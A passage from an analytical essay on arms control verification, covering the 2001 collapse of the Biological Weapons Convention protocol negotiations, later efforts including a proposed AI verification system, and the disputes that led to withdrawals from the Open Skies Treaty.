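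Rosenberg adds that American companies already accepted more intrusive inspections by the Food and Drug Administration and by countries that imported their medicines. This is a good answer to the claim that no outsider could safely enter a factory. It is less convincing as evidence that companies would agree to visits under the protocol, because a company that admits a foreign drug inspector gets to sell its medicine in return. A protocol visit would have brought no such benefit, so even a small risk to a valuable strain may not have seemed worth taking.

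She also accuses American officials of encouraging industry's criticism and hiding their own objections behind it. Kelly's account of Pfizer suggests that the companies' alarm was real, but officials could still have used it.

### Who weakened the draft

The United States was responsible for several weaknesses in the text. Rosenberg writes that its negotiators insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites and, in 2001, opposed declaring any production plants except those for vaccines. They ruled out sampling on visits and obtained the rule that gave the host control of access. They also weakened the purpose of random visits, from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence that they were consistent. Ward confirms that Washington wanted these visits to improve transparency, not to confirm declarations. The European Union, by contrast, called random visits essential in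 1999, according to the Acronym Institute. Ward and Rosenberg both say that American officials were too divided to lead the talks.

Russia's proposals would have done more damage. In 1995 it asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms in the convention, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes", saying it needed them to understand the convention's scope. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to set threshold quantities of dangerous agents, below which a site would be presumed innocent. A threshold works for uranium because a bomb needs a certain amount, but bacteria multiply, so a small stock can soon become a large one. Ward suspected that Russia was trying to create legal cover for illegal work.

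Russia's position on investigations supports that suspicion. It at first wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to be able to authorise them. It later proposed a long review that would have excluded evidence from defectors, who had done most to expose its programme. It also opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks. When the Americans mentioned Sverdlovsk, it repeated the story about tainted meat, although President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 to offensive work there. In 2001 Russia and China demanded that Tóth remove outbreak investigations from his text. Ward considers China's motives less clear.

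Pakistan said it would support the protocol only if a state could refuse a challenge investigation on grounds of national security. That would have let any guilty government keep investigators out. The United States was in a weak position to object, because its own 1998 law lets the president refuse inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same grounds. Pakistan, China, India and Iran also wanted compulsory consultations before any investigation, which would have given a violator more time to remove evidence.

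In a 1999 paper, the developing countries also proposed that the organisation make fewer random visits if more states than expected asked for assistance visits. Ward thought this showed that many of these governments cared little about biological weapons. Pearson (1999), in *Visits*, was more hopeful, because the proposal meant that most of the negotiating states now accepted a package that included random visits. But he also warned that it could reduce the number of random visits to zero. Tóth solved the problem by reserving at least half of all visits for random ones.

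Export controls caused the deepest disagreement. Exporting countries, mostly Western, co-ordinate their restrictions on sensitive chemical and biological equipment through the Australia Group. Iran and China called these restrictions discriminatory and wanted to abolish the group. One bracketed clause in a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group would have barred states from using the convention to restrict trade for peaceful purposes. Another proposal, which India and Pakistan also backed, would have let a panel of experts overrule a government's refusal to export.

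These countries had a reasonable complaint, because they had promised not to make biological weapons and the convention had promised them access to peaceful technology in return. But Ward points out that an exporter would have had to show the panel secret intelligence to justify refusing an export, and risk losing its sources. Italy asked whether the countries behind the idea would let an international body overturn their own refusals. Tóth's text offered only guidelines and voluntary consultations. China and Iran considered this too little, while Italy and the European Union objected even to the consultations.

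### Would the others have agreed?

Ward argues that the negotiations would have failed even if the United States had accepted Tóth's text. On 4 May 2001 China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for a return to the rolling text, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have blocked an agreement. In Ward's view, Western governments would have had to choose between a harmful protocol and no protocol.

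Rissanen, who reported on the talks from Geneva, gives a more hopeful picture. About forty countries supported Tóth's text as the basis for further work. Iran said it was willing to discuss his proposals if the rolling text remained as a "safety net", and by the last week of the May session several of the reluctant states were commenting on them in detail. In June the Russian foreign ministry said it was realistic to adopt a protocol that year. Ward himself notes that some states also attacked the chairmen's texts in the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks and won further concessions, but those texts still became the basis for treaties. He believes the opposition this time was broader and more intense.

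Ward was defending his own delegation's record, and Rosenberg was trying to save the protocol. Ward's evidence on what the other states demanded is strong, because much of it comes from papers they submitted. He has much less evidence about what they would finally have accepted. They had little reason to reveal this while the American delegation sat almost silent through the spring session. Brugger reports in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that, according to an official in Geneva, China and others were reluctant to negotiate on the text without knowing what Washington would do. Iran warned that it would "not tolerate" making concessions only to see the agreement undermined at the last stage. When the talks resumed on 23 July, the United States had still not announced whether it would accept the text.

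## The American rejection of July 2001 and what followed

By the morning of 25 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries active in the talks had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a treaty. Donald Mahley then said the United States could not support it. A senior State Department official told reporters that day that an American review had found 37 problems with the draft, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

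Mahley made broader arguments instead of going through the 37, and several of them would count against almost any inspection of biology. Within weeks, three British academics who supported the protocol answered him nearly line by line in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), which calls the decision a huge mistake. The paper's tone is angry and its criticism is sometimes unfair, but it quotes many earlier statements by Mahley and his government, some of which are hard to reconcile with the speech.

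### Ten thousand sites and seven visits

Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites relevant to the convention, and that the list kept changing, so no declaration could cover them all. Under the draft, states would have declared an almost random set of sites, and visitors would have seen only a random few of those. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and said it would deter nobody.

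Suppose that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 100 of them and receives the draft's maximum of seven random visits a year. The chance that visitors reach a secret weapons project then depends on where the government has put it:

| Location of the secret work | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance of a visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice among all 10,000 sites | 0.07% | 0.7% |
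| One of the 100 declared sites | 7% | 52% |
| An undeclared site | 0% | 0% |

Mahley was right about the arithmetic. A government that wants to cheat would choose the location deliberately. Because it writes the declaration itself, it can put the work at a site it hasn't declared, where random visits would never find it. Even a visit to the right building might turn up nothing.

Pearson and colleagues reply that the declarations were meant to cover only the most relevant sites. National surveys had suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy about 40, and the five Nordic countries about 50 together. These figures show that the paperwork would have been manageable. They do not answer Mahley's objection, because the surveys counted only sites that would have to be declared, and a cheat could use others.

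They do better when they point out that Mahley was complaining about incomplete declarations after his own delegation had argued for shorter lists.

Mahley also said that the Chemical Weapons Convention was a poor model. He argued that its inspectors could visit every important plant regularly because the factories that make the key ingredients are limited in number and easy to recognise. Pearson and colleagues show that he exaggerated. States need not declare a chemical plant as a producer if it could make a listed substance but does not. In 2000 the OPCW expected about 5,500 general organic chemical plants to be open to inspection and planned to inspect six of them, or about 0.1 per cent. If states had declared 2,500 biological sites worldwide, 90 random visits a year would have reached 3.6 per cent of them.

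So the United States had already accepted a treaty that sampled a smaller share of one large class of sites. But gaps in inspection matter more for biological weapons. Ward notes that a few kilograms of a biological agent, spread widely over a city, could sicken or kill many thousands of people, while the same amount of a chemical agent could not. A sampling rate high enough to discourage a chemical arsenal may therefore be useless against a small biological one.

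Mahley never compared the draft with the convention as it stood. Without a protocol, governments had only a patchy, voluntary exchange of information and no visits. Australia's delegate made the same point more gently, saying that no system offered absolute verification but that this one would make cheating harder. When a reporter asked about this, Mahley answered that the draft's flaws outweighed any transparency it might add. He said in the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that any information the protocol produced would not support a judgement about whether a state was complying.

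That goes too far, because random visits would have caused problems for a programme as large as Biopreparat. Their benefit was probably small, but it was not zero, so the case for rejecting them depends heavily on how much harm they would have done.

### The wrong countries

Mahley complained that most visits would go to the countries least likely to have weapons programmes. Countries with many laboratories and vaccine plants would declare the most sites, and most of those countries were rich democracies.

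Pearson and colleagues thought it "needlessly divisive" to sort members into suspects and non-suspects, and saw no chance that the rest of the world would accept a treaty aimed at a few. They added that the Chemical Weapons Convention's routine inspections directly affected fewer than 40 per cent of its members. The draft also limited how unevenly random visits could fall, by capping them at seven per country out of 60 to 90 a year worldwide. The United States could therefore have received no more than about 8 to 12 per cent of them.

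Both sides were describing the same feature. If every member faces the same rules, inspectors will spend most of their time with honest hosts, but suspect states will not join a treaty that names them in advance. The usual solution is to have random visits for everyone and a separate procedure for investigating suspicions. Mahley told reporters that he had no great difficulty with investigations of suspect sites, including undeclared ones, though he thought this draft would make them ineffective. Washington objected that visits could not be aimed at suspects, yet in February 2001 Mahley's delegation had proposed weakening field investigations, which could be. One of its papers proposed letting investigators look only at areas outside buildings, and another proposed letting the host refuse to hand over a sample.

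### Biodefence, and what the newspapers found

The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and Mahley argued that it therefore had the most to lose. An enemy might learn from inspectors or declarations which diseases American troops could not yet resist. He also said that if states could leave some biodefence work undeclared, a cheat could hide a weapons programme there, but if they had to declare everything, the risk to secrets would become "truly unbearable".

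Pearson and colleagues answer that the draft did not call for disclosing vulnerabilities or any other secret information, that the American government already published more about its biodefence than any other, and that other countries with such programmes were content. Spain and Australia had each held a practice visit at a biodefence site in 2000. If Mahley had the published American programme in mind, these points make his fear look exaggerated.

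On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the draft protocol, the New York Times described three projects that Washington had not made public. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market and run it with harmless bacteria, to see how easily a terrorist or a hostile state could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a genetically altered strain of anthrax, like one that Russian scientists had reported, to find out whether the American vaccine would stop it. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such work secret had been a significant reason for the rejection.

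The government said that all three projects were defensive and lawful. The bomblet was the hardest to justify, because the convention lets states keep small amounts of germs for protective purposes but has no matching exception to its ban on weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use. Whether a copy built for testing counts as designed for hostile use is open to interpretation, and American officials would not readily have accepted the same argument from Russia.

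These reports are the best evidence that the biodefence objection was sincere, but they also change its meaning. Washington wanted to protect knowledge useful to an enemy, such as a hole in the anthrax vaccine. It also wanted to keep secret the existence of work that would have alarmed other governments, which inspections are supposed to reveal. The editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, published the same month, argued that other states would generally find it reassuring if a government routinely declared the location and general nature of its biodefence work. If the same facts leaked instead, they could help officials elsewhere who wanted to start provocative programmes of their own.

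The Nevada factory supports Mahley on a different point, that random visits to declared sites would not catch a government secretly building a plant in earnest. As an experiment, a small American team had assembled a working production plant from ordinary commercial equipment without attracting attention, and another government could do the same.

### Secrets in the layout

Mahley's argument about trade secrets was more careful than its critics acknowledged. He said that valuable information in biotechnology is varied and often looks innocent. A plant's total capacity shows how large a market the company expects and how much it might earn. The arrangement of ordinary equipment may explain why the plant is more efficient than its rivals. A company would have to hide a great deal and still could not be sure what a visitor had worked out from the rest.

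At Resende, Brazil knew that its secret lay in the bearings and could put a screen in front of them, but a company whose secret is the arrangement of the whole room has no obvious part to screen.

Against this, Pearson and colleagues list eleven practice visits that governments reported between 1996 and 2000, including one to a vaccine and serum plant in Iran. They conclude that the kind of visits proposed in the draft carried minimal risk. They also compare the burden of these visits with that of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections. A random visit would have lasted no more than two days, with no more than four visitors, while the FDA was making about 22,000 inspections a year in the United States.

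The FDA figure refutes the complaint about disruption, but not the complaint about leaks, because FDA inspectors work for the company's own government. The practice visits are better evidence about leaks. Their weakness is that a host can't easily tell what visitors inferred from the number of fermenters, even if it can tell whether they saw a document.

Mahley had been much less worried ten months earlier. In September 2000 he told a congressional subcommittee that chemical weapons inspections at military and commercial sites had not sacrificed sensitive information, and that he was confident the United States could achieve equal protection in biology by the time any protocol was in place. A new administration is entitled to reach a different judgement, but Mahley told reporters in July 2001 that he had made "the same points" under the previous one, which was not true of the risk to sensitive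 information.

The risk was probably real for a few companies but small for the industry as a whole. Seven visits a year, not all of them to companies, could not have exposed many production lines. The draft might have reduced the risk further by letting a company reject visitors with ties to a competitor, or by keeping capacity figures out of reports. Mahley said no modification would help, so nobody found out whether such changes would have satisfied the industry. He denied that the industry's lobbying had decided the matter.

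### When covering up looks like guilt

A company that used the draft's protections fully might seem to be hiding something. Mahley warned that hostile governments or business rivals could exploit this by making false allegations. The company could clear its name only by revealing what it had wanted to protect, and by then the publicity might already have hurt its business.

Pearson and colleagues replied that people had made the same prediction about chemical inspections and that it had not come true. This was a fair point, but those inspections had been running for only four years, and no state had yet requested a challenge inspection.

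A stronger answer is the draft's rule that visitors could not report a refused request for access. Whatever its faults, the rule protected companies against exactly what Mahley described. A visitor could still have gossiped, but that is true under every inspection treaty.

Countries can also make false accusations without the protocol. In 1997 Cuba called a formal meeting under the existing convention and accused the United States of dropping crop pests on the island from an aircraft. The convention's members had no inspectors to send and could not settle the matter. Letting inspectors in may be the quickest way for an innocent country to refute such an accusation.

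Some American officials made the danger sound worse than it was. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, told CNN that the draft would allow "Libyan and Iraqi inspectors to start poking around American pharmaceutical companies". The inspectors would have worked for an international organisation, not for their governments. Their nationalities might still have worried a company, as inspectors' nationalities had worried West German industry in the 1960s.

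### Useless and dangerous at once

According to Mahley, a random visit would have had "almost no chance" of finding anything at a guilty site, yet it could damage an innocent one. Both claims can be true, most obviously when the guilty site has not been declared. They can also both be true of declared sites if evidence of a weapon is easier to remove than evidence of a trade secret. A cheat can sterilise a fermenter and empty a freezer before the visitors arrive, but an honest company cannot rearrange its factory to hide its trade secrets. The draft also let the host control access, so a dishonest host could show very little, while an honest one could reveal too much in trying to seem open.

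But Mahley's two claims conflict when both depend on the same observation. If a skilled visitor can estimate a firm's sales from its equipment, the visitor can also notice that a vaccine plant has ten times the capacity its sales require. Mahley used the first point to argue that visits were dangerous and left out the second. Both claims are true of a small programme in an unlisted building. They are much less convincing for a large programme hidden in commercial plants, such as another Biopreparat, because its operators would have had to explain the plants' size.

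### The Senate and the exporters

Two of Mahley's objections had little to do with what inspectors might see. The first was that the Senate would probably not approve the treaty. He said the American delegation had repeatedly told the others what the Senate would need, and that the draft did not provide it. He admitted that other countries could in theory abuse some of these conditions but said the United States would not.

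The Senate was a real constraint. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which had rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 and had attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Pearson and colleagues blame the executive branch for doing too little to inform Congress during the negotiations, and contrast this with Britain, where a parliamentary committee had backed a strong protocol. They may be right, but there is no way of knowing whether more briefings would have won the necessary votes. Other governments cannot test an objection based on what the Senate would accept. They were expected to accept weaker rules because American politics required them, and to trust that only bad actors would misuse the exemptions.

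The other objection concerned trade. That same week, one delegation had demanded that "any parallel export control regimes" be dissolved once the protocol took effect. Mahley said the convention is "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty" and that the United States would never give up the Australia Group.

Pearson and colleagues point out that Mahley was attacking another delegation's speech. Tóth's text left the Australia Group alone and would have required each member to review its controls on transfers and, if necessary, introduce new ones. So Mahley's argument fails as a criticism of the text, but it was more reasonable as a prediction about the negotiations, because the negotiators worked by consensus and Iran had said there would be no protocol until they resolved the dispute over transfers.

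### Who ended the talks

Reactions in Geneva were milder than might be expected, partly because newspapers had been predicting the decision since April. The European Union said it did not share the American conclusion and wanted to preserve the results of six years' work. Russia expressed disappointment and anxiety, and the Non-Aligned Movement issued a short statement of regret. Iran was harsher, complaining that if Washington doubted the whole idea of a protocol, it could have saved everyone time by saying so years earlier.

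Iran's criticism had some merit. The record of the 1994 conference that set up the talks shows Mahley calling for binding measures, including site visits, as a "solid foundation for the verification regime". In 2001 he told reporters that the United States had never regarded the talks as about verification and had thought since 1991 that nobody could verify the convention. Pearson and colleagues also count 16 American working papers out of more than 450, against 78 from South Africa, and infer that Washington had not been pressing its concerns. The count is weak evidence, because delegates can also object from the floor, but the 1994 statement is harder to reconcile with what Mahley said in 2001.

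The public record of that week supports those who blame Washington. Nearly every participant had just endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for finishing the protocol. Iran said a consensus had been emerging for the first time. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol.

However, endorsing a text as a basis for negotiation is much easier than accepting it, especially when everyone expects someone else to block it. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, reports a suspicion in Geneva that a few states had spoken up only to "score cheap points". Australia, which wanted the protocol, reminded the others that the protocol's fate depended on much more than the American position. It said that some countries had never shown any urgency, and that others wanted weaker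 compliance rules or an end to export controls.

That supports Ward's view that the talks were already deadlocked. He cites a May 2001 paper in which nine countries, including India and Mexico as well as China and Iran, insisted on legally binding export guidelines in the protocol. Russia was still unhappy about definitions. None of these countries had withdrawn its demands in writing by July.

The deal was not nearly finished in July 2001, because the hardest bargaining, on exports and investigations, still lay ahead. But the deadlock in May might have ended by November, and some of the states that had rejected Tóth's text in the spring were willing to discuss it in July. The United States refused to take part in the bargaining that would have shown which of them were serious. If American officials had been sure that Iran or Russia would block the treaty, they could have waited and let those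 states take the blame. Their decision not to wait suggests they thought the treaty might succeed, or at least saw some harm in seeming to go along with it.

Pearson and colleagues urged the other governments to finish the protocol without the United States, but most chose not to, because they did not want to bind their own industries while the largest biotechnology industry in the world stayed outside it. The delegates spent the rest of the session on a report of their work, but failed to agree on it because they could not settle whether to blame Washington.

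Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion about the protocol as Bush's. Elisa Harris, who had co-ordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have embraced it. Harris was closer to the policy, but she was also defending it, and neither could know what the Senate would have done.

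### The December conference

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn. On 1 November President Bush proposed his own measures for strengthening the convention, none of which involved regular visits to sites. He asked every member to make biological weapons work a crime under national law, to control dangerous germs more strictly and to draw up a code of conduct for scientists. He also wanted an effective United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks.

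The convention's review conference opened on 19 November. John Bolton, who led the American delegation, named states he said were breaking the convention. He argued that the protocol would have given such states a "safe harbor" and everyone else a false sense of security. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) reply in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that a cheat would more likely have stayed out of the protocol than risked exposure by joining. A journalist repeatedly asked Bolton why the United States had not used the convention's consultation procedure for its accusations, as Cuba had, but he did not give a reason.

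On 7 December, the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead. No other country wanted this. In Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*, a European official calls the timing "sabotage", while Bolton says that the last day is when people negotiate and that he had hinted at the idea for weeks. An American official claimed that the conference would have failed anyway because of a disagreement over how to describe non-compliance, and that the Europeans and the Non-Aligned Movement had used the proposal as an excuse. This repeated the argument of July. Delegates suspended the conference for a year.

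When Washington rejected the protocol in July, it promised to consult on something better, but in December it proposed abolishing the only body with a mandate to negotiate binding inspections. That makes it harder to believe that Washington objected only to Tóth's text.

Pearson and colleagues were too pessimistic when they predicted that any new American ideas would be "dead on arrival". Before the conference broke down, delegates had largely agreed on several measures in the American package, including criminal laws, disease surveillance and a scientists' code of conduct. Governments were willing to co-operate on measures like these, which did not require them to admit inspectors.

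### Biological verification since 2001

When the members met again in November 2002, they agreed to hold annual meetings on a few such topics. In 2006 they gave the convention a support unit with a staff of three. In December 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not return to the protocol negotiations, saying that a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification. So this part of Mahley's case was more than a Bush administration talking point, although by then reopening the talks had also become much harder politically.

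Some governments kept inviting foreign experts into their laboratories. France did so in 2013, and Germany opened a military biodefence institute to visitors in 2016. These visits weaken the claim that such places are too sensitive for outsiders, but they provide no evidence about governments that do not want visitors.

Without an agreed way to check accusations, the convention's members could not settle one that Russia made in 2022. After invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. The members met that September to discuss the charge and reached no agreed conclusion. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

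Tóth's protocol might not have made it much easier to force an investigation, since Russia would have needed a majority of the Executive Council. But Ukraine could have invited the organisation's staff to look, and years of routine declarations and visits might already have answered most of the questions. Mahley had feared that a protocol would expose the United States to unfounded charges, but Russia made such charges without one, and the United States had no neutral inspectors to cite in its defence.

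Later that year the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda for the first time since 2001. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it was still meeting in December 2026, and its task may be growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and materiel, as well as risks that AI makes worse. Each addition would lengthen the list of relevant sites, which was Mahley's first complaint.

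In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by building an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". This was a sharp change for the United States, which had called the convention unverifiable for more than thirty years. Trump did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or whether anyone would visit the sites it flagged.

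Software might help with the sampling problem by comparing purchases, publications, satellite images and disease reports to suggest where to look. Suppose one of the 10,000 relevant sites in the country described earlier hides a weapons programme. A system that flagged 95 per cent of sites with such programmes and 5 per cent of those without would flag about 500 innocent laboratories. Seven visits a year to flagged sites would then have about a 1.3 per cent chance of reaching the right one, which is about 19 times better than choosing at random but still poor. More visits or much greater accuracy would help, but engineers have very few known weapons programmes to learn from. Other governments would also want to know who had chosen the data, and a suspect could dismiss the result as an American accusation because the software was American.

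More than a year after Trump's speech, the members had not adopted such a system. On 7 December 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres told the working group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also said that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

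## The Open Skies Treaty and the two withdrawals

The inspections that Mahley rejected would have sent visitors into laboratories and factories. The Open Skies Treaty, which North American and European governments signed in March 1992, instead let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over any part of one another's territory. It revived Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual overflights, took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. The United States and Russia both used the treaty for years but had left it by the end of 2021.

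### Open territory, limited cameras

No member could declare a place off limits, even a military base. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the host country could propose changes to a route because of weather or flight safety, but it could not use those changes to keep an area out of view.

The observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving, but revealed its route only once it was in the country. The two sides then had up to eight hours to settle the details, and the flight could begin 24 hours after the observers submitted their plan. SWP's *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, argues that this schedule limited the host's ability to move large forces out of sight. A host could still pause a sensitive exercise or move a new aircraft into a hangar.

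The treaty set a quota for how many flights each member had to accept a year. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany, Britain and several others, and two for Portugal. No member could use more than half of another's quota, so the United States could fly over Russia at most 21 times a year.

The treaty protected secrets mainly by limiting the sensors the aircraft could carry. It allowed four kinds of sensor and capped the ground resolution of each. The text published by the Government of Canada defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects at which an observer can tell them apart.

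| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | In use by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 centimetres | Yes |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | Yes |
| Infrared scanners, which work at night | 50 centimetres | No |
| Radar, which works through cloud | 3 metres | No |

An analyst using images with a resolution of 30 centimetres can distinguish a battle tank from other armoured vehicles and one type of missile from another, but learns nothing about radar emissions or the software that guides a weapon. By 2020 the best commercial satellite images had about the same resolution.

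A camera picks up finer detail from lower down. One that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 from 1,000, so a rule about the camera alone would have done little to limit the detail in the pictures. Experts from the member states therefore examined each new combination of aircraft and camera and set the lowest height at which it could operate. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) describes how inspectors checked the covers on the camera windows at each airfield on the way in, to make sure that nobody had taken pictures early. They also checked the software that processed the images. Host officials were on board during the observation. The host received a copy of every picture, and any other member could buy one.

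Brazil protected its centrifuges at Resende by covering parts of them. An Open Skies host could also cover equipment before a flight, but it could not close off an area. It had to rely on the camera's limits to protect anything left in the open, much as a centrifuge operator relies on a radiation test that gives only a yes or no.

### An uneven record

Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, about a third of them over Russia and Belarus. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty* reports nearly 200 American flights over Russia and about 70 Russian flights over the United States. NATO members did not fly over each other.

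Russia complained about this imbalance. NATO members could get pictures of Russia from one another, whereas Russia had no comparable group of allies photographing NATO countries. Russia had also hosted over 500 missions and had to keep 13 airfields and 28 alternates ready for them. This burden came from each government's choice of whom to watch. Russia used almost all of its own quota, mostly over Europe. Only 12 per cent of its flights were over the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021).

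The flights mattered most to countries without their own satellites. Western governments made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine between March and July 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea. The Russian Foreign Ministry says the pictures from that summer proved that Russian forces were not massing on the border. Russia's cancellation of an American flight that April makes this claim less convincing. According to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a timeline from an American non-profit, US officials said Russia cancelled the flight to limit spying on its military activity near Ukraine.

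Even the United States learned from the flights. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes a former senior official who said the flights had photographed Russian railway lines that are hard to capture in a single satellite pass. These pictures helped analysts understand how Russia might move nuclear warheads. American officials also used the flights to preview sites they would later inspect under nuclear treaties.

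### Five hundred kilometres over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of Russia. In 2014 a Polish mission flew back and forth over it for several hours, and the authorities had to close the local airspace to other aircraft. The treaty allowed a flight of about 5,000 kilometres from an airfield near Moscow and did not limit how much of that distance observers could fly over one region. Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres.

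The disruption gave Russia a practical reason for its limit, which left most of the region open to observation. The Foreign Ministry calculates that one flight could still photograph between 77 and 98 per cent of Kaliningrad, against 2.7 per cent of Alaska, which also has a distance limit. The comparison is misleading because Alaska is more than a hundred times larger. The fairest reading seems to be SWP's, that the Kaliningrad limit did not defeat the treaty's purpose but Russia had no right to impose it without the other members' agreement.

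In February 2020 Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian mission fly 505 kilometres over the region, five more than its limit. Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, still said Russia treated its legal obligations more like "guidelines or options".

The dispute over flights near Georgia was about recognition and had little to do with secrecy. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border of a non-member country. From 2010 Russia applied this rule along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it had recognised as independent. Accepting the restriction would have meant treating them as separate countries. Cameras could see into the restricted strip from outside it, and by Moscow's figures the strip made up only 0.02 per cent of Russian territory. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights. This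 quarrel kept the members from agreeing on flight quotas for 2018, and no regular flights took place anywhere that year.

The refusal of September 2019 was more serious. Russia had approved a joint American and Canadian flight plan over Tsentr, one of its largest military exercises, but air traffic controllers then stopped the second leg. Moscow said the airspace was too crowded with military aircraft to be safe and offered other dates, which the observers declined. The danger may have been real, but a large exercise is what neighbours most want to see, and the troops might have left before a later flight. If a host may cite safety whenever its forces are busy, it can block flights when they would be most useful.

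In 2017 the United States announced restrictions of its own in retaliation for the Kaliningrad limit. It limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. Russia says the correct limit for Hawaii was at least 1,160 kilometres and that, without the overnight stays, tired crews made the flights less safe. It then stopped letting the United States use some Russian airfields. The American retaliation put pressure on Moscow but made it harder for Washington to present itself as the side that kept the rules.

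None of these restrictions hid much of Russia for long. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the State Department's public reports raised concerns from 2005 but did not formally find Russia "in violation" until 2018. Still, the treaty's opponents could cite more disputes each year. In August 2018 an American law suspended funding for the treaty until Russia complied completely. European governments that wanted to save the treaty also had to admit that Russia was not implementing it properly.

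### The same resolution, a different camera

Manufacturers were making less film for aerial photography, so members had to move to digital cameras, and Russia was the first to do so. The 30-centimetre cap also applied to digital pictures, and a member could use a new sensor only if it was commercially available to all the others. Even so, American experts refused to approve Russia's first digital aircraft in September 2013. The Russian Foreign Ministry says that the Americans were the only ones to refuse, gave no explanation and consented eight months later. In 2016 the Republican chairmen of three committees in the House of Representatives urged President Obama not to allow digital cameras on flights over the United States, but his administration allowed them. In September 2018 the Trump administration delayed approving a newer Russian aircraft, but later did so.

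The Congressional Research Service reports that some American military and intelligence officials thought better optics would help Russia make up for its weak satellites. Digital pictures are also easier to copy, search and compare, even if they are no sharper. The treaty capped the detail in each picture, but it did not limit what an analyst could learn by combining hundreds of them with maps, satellite images and public records. For example, an analyst who learns little from a photograph of one electrical substation might work out from pictures of the whole grid which three substations a city cannot do without.

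Certification could not remove that worry about intelligence collection, because it tested only the camera. However, Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who then ran the US Navy's submarine missile programmes, told Congress in 2016 that the flights were "of only incremental value" to Russian intelligence.

### The American case for leaving

On 21 May 2020 Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States would leave the treaty in six months. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), in the American Journal of International Law, quotes his main grounds: the disputes over Kaliningrad, Georgia and the 2019 exercise, and Russia's choice of a refuelling airfield in occupied Crimea, which he saw as an attempt to advance its claim to the peninsula.

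Pompeo also accused Russia of having "weaponized" the treaty, a graver charge. He said Russia appeared to be using the images to help plan strikes with precision-guided conventional weapons on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. When reporters asked Ford for details, he said he could not give them. He added that Russia's conduct was "not a violation per se" but badly damaged trust. Members had promised to use the images only for the treaty's purposes, but that promise was almost impossible to check because inspectors could not see what military planners did with the images.

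*Crocodile tears*, an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, blames Russia for the treaty's troubles. It says that in autumn 2019 the United States gave NATO members confidential information about the infrastructure flights. Outsiders cannot judge that evidence, but the allies had access to it, and none of them supported the withdrawal. Twelve European governments said that they shared the concerns about Russia's conduct but regretted the American decision. German foreign minister Heiko Maas said that he and his French, Polish and British counterparts had repeatedly told Pompeo that the problems did not justify leaving.

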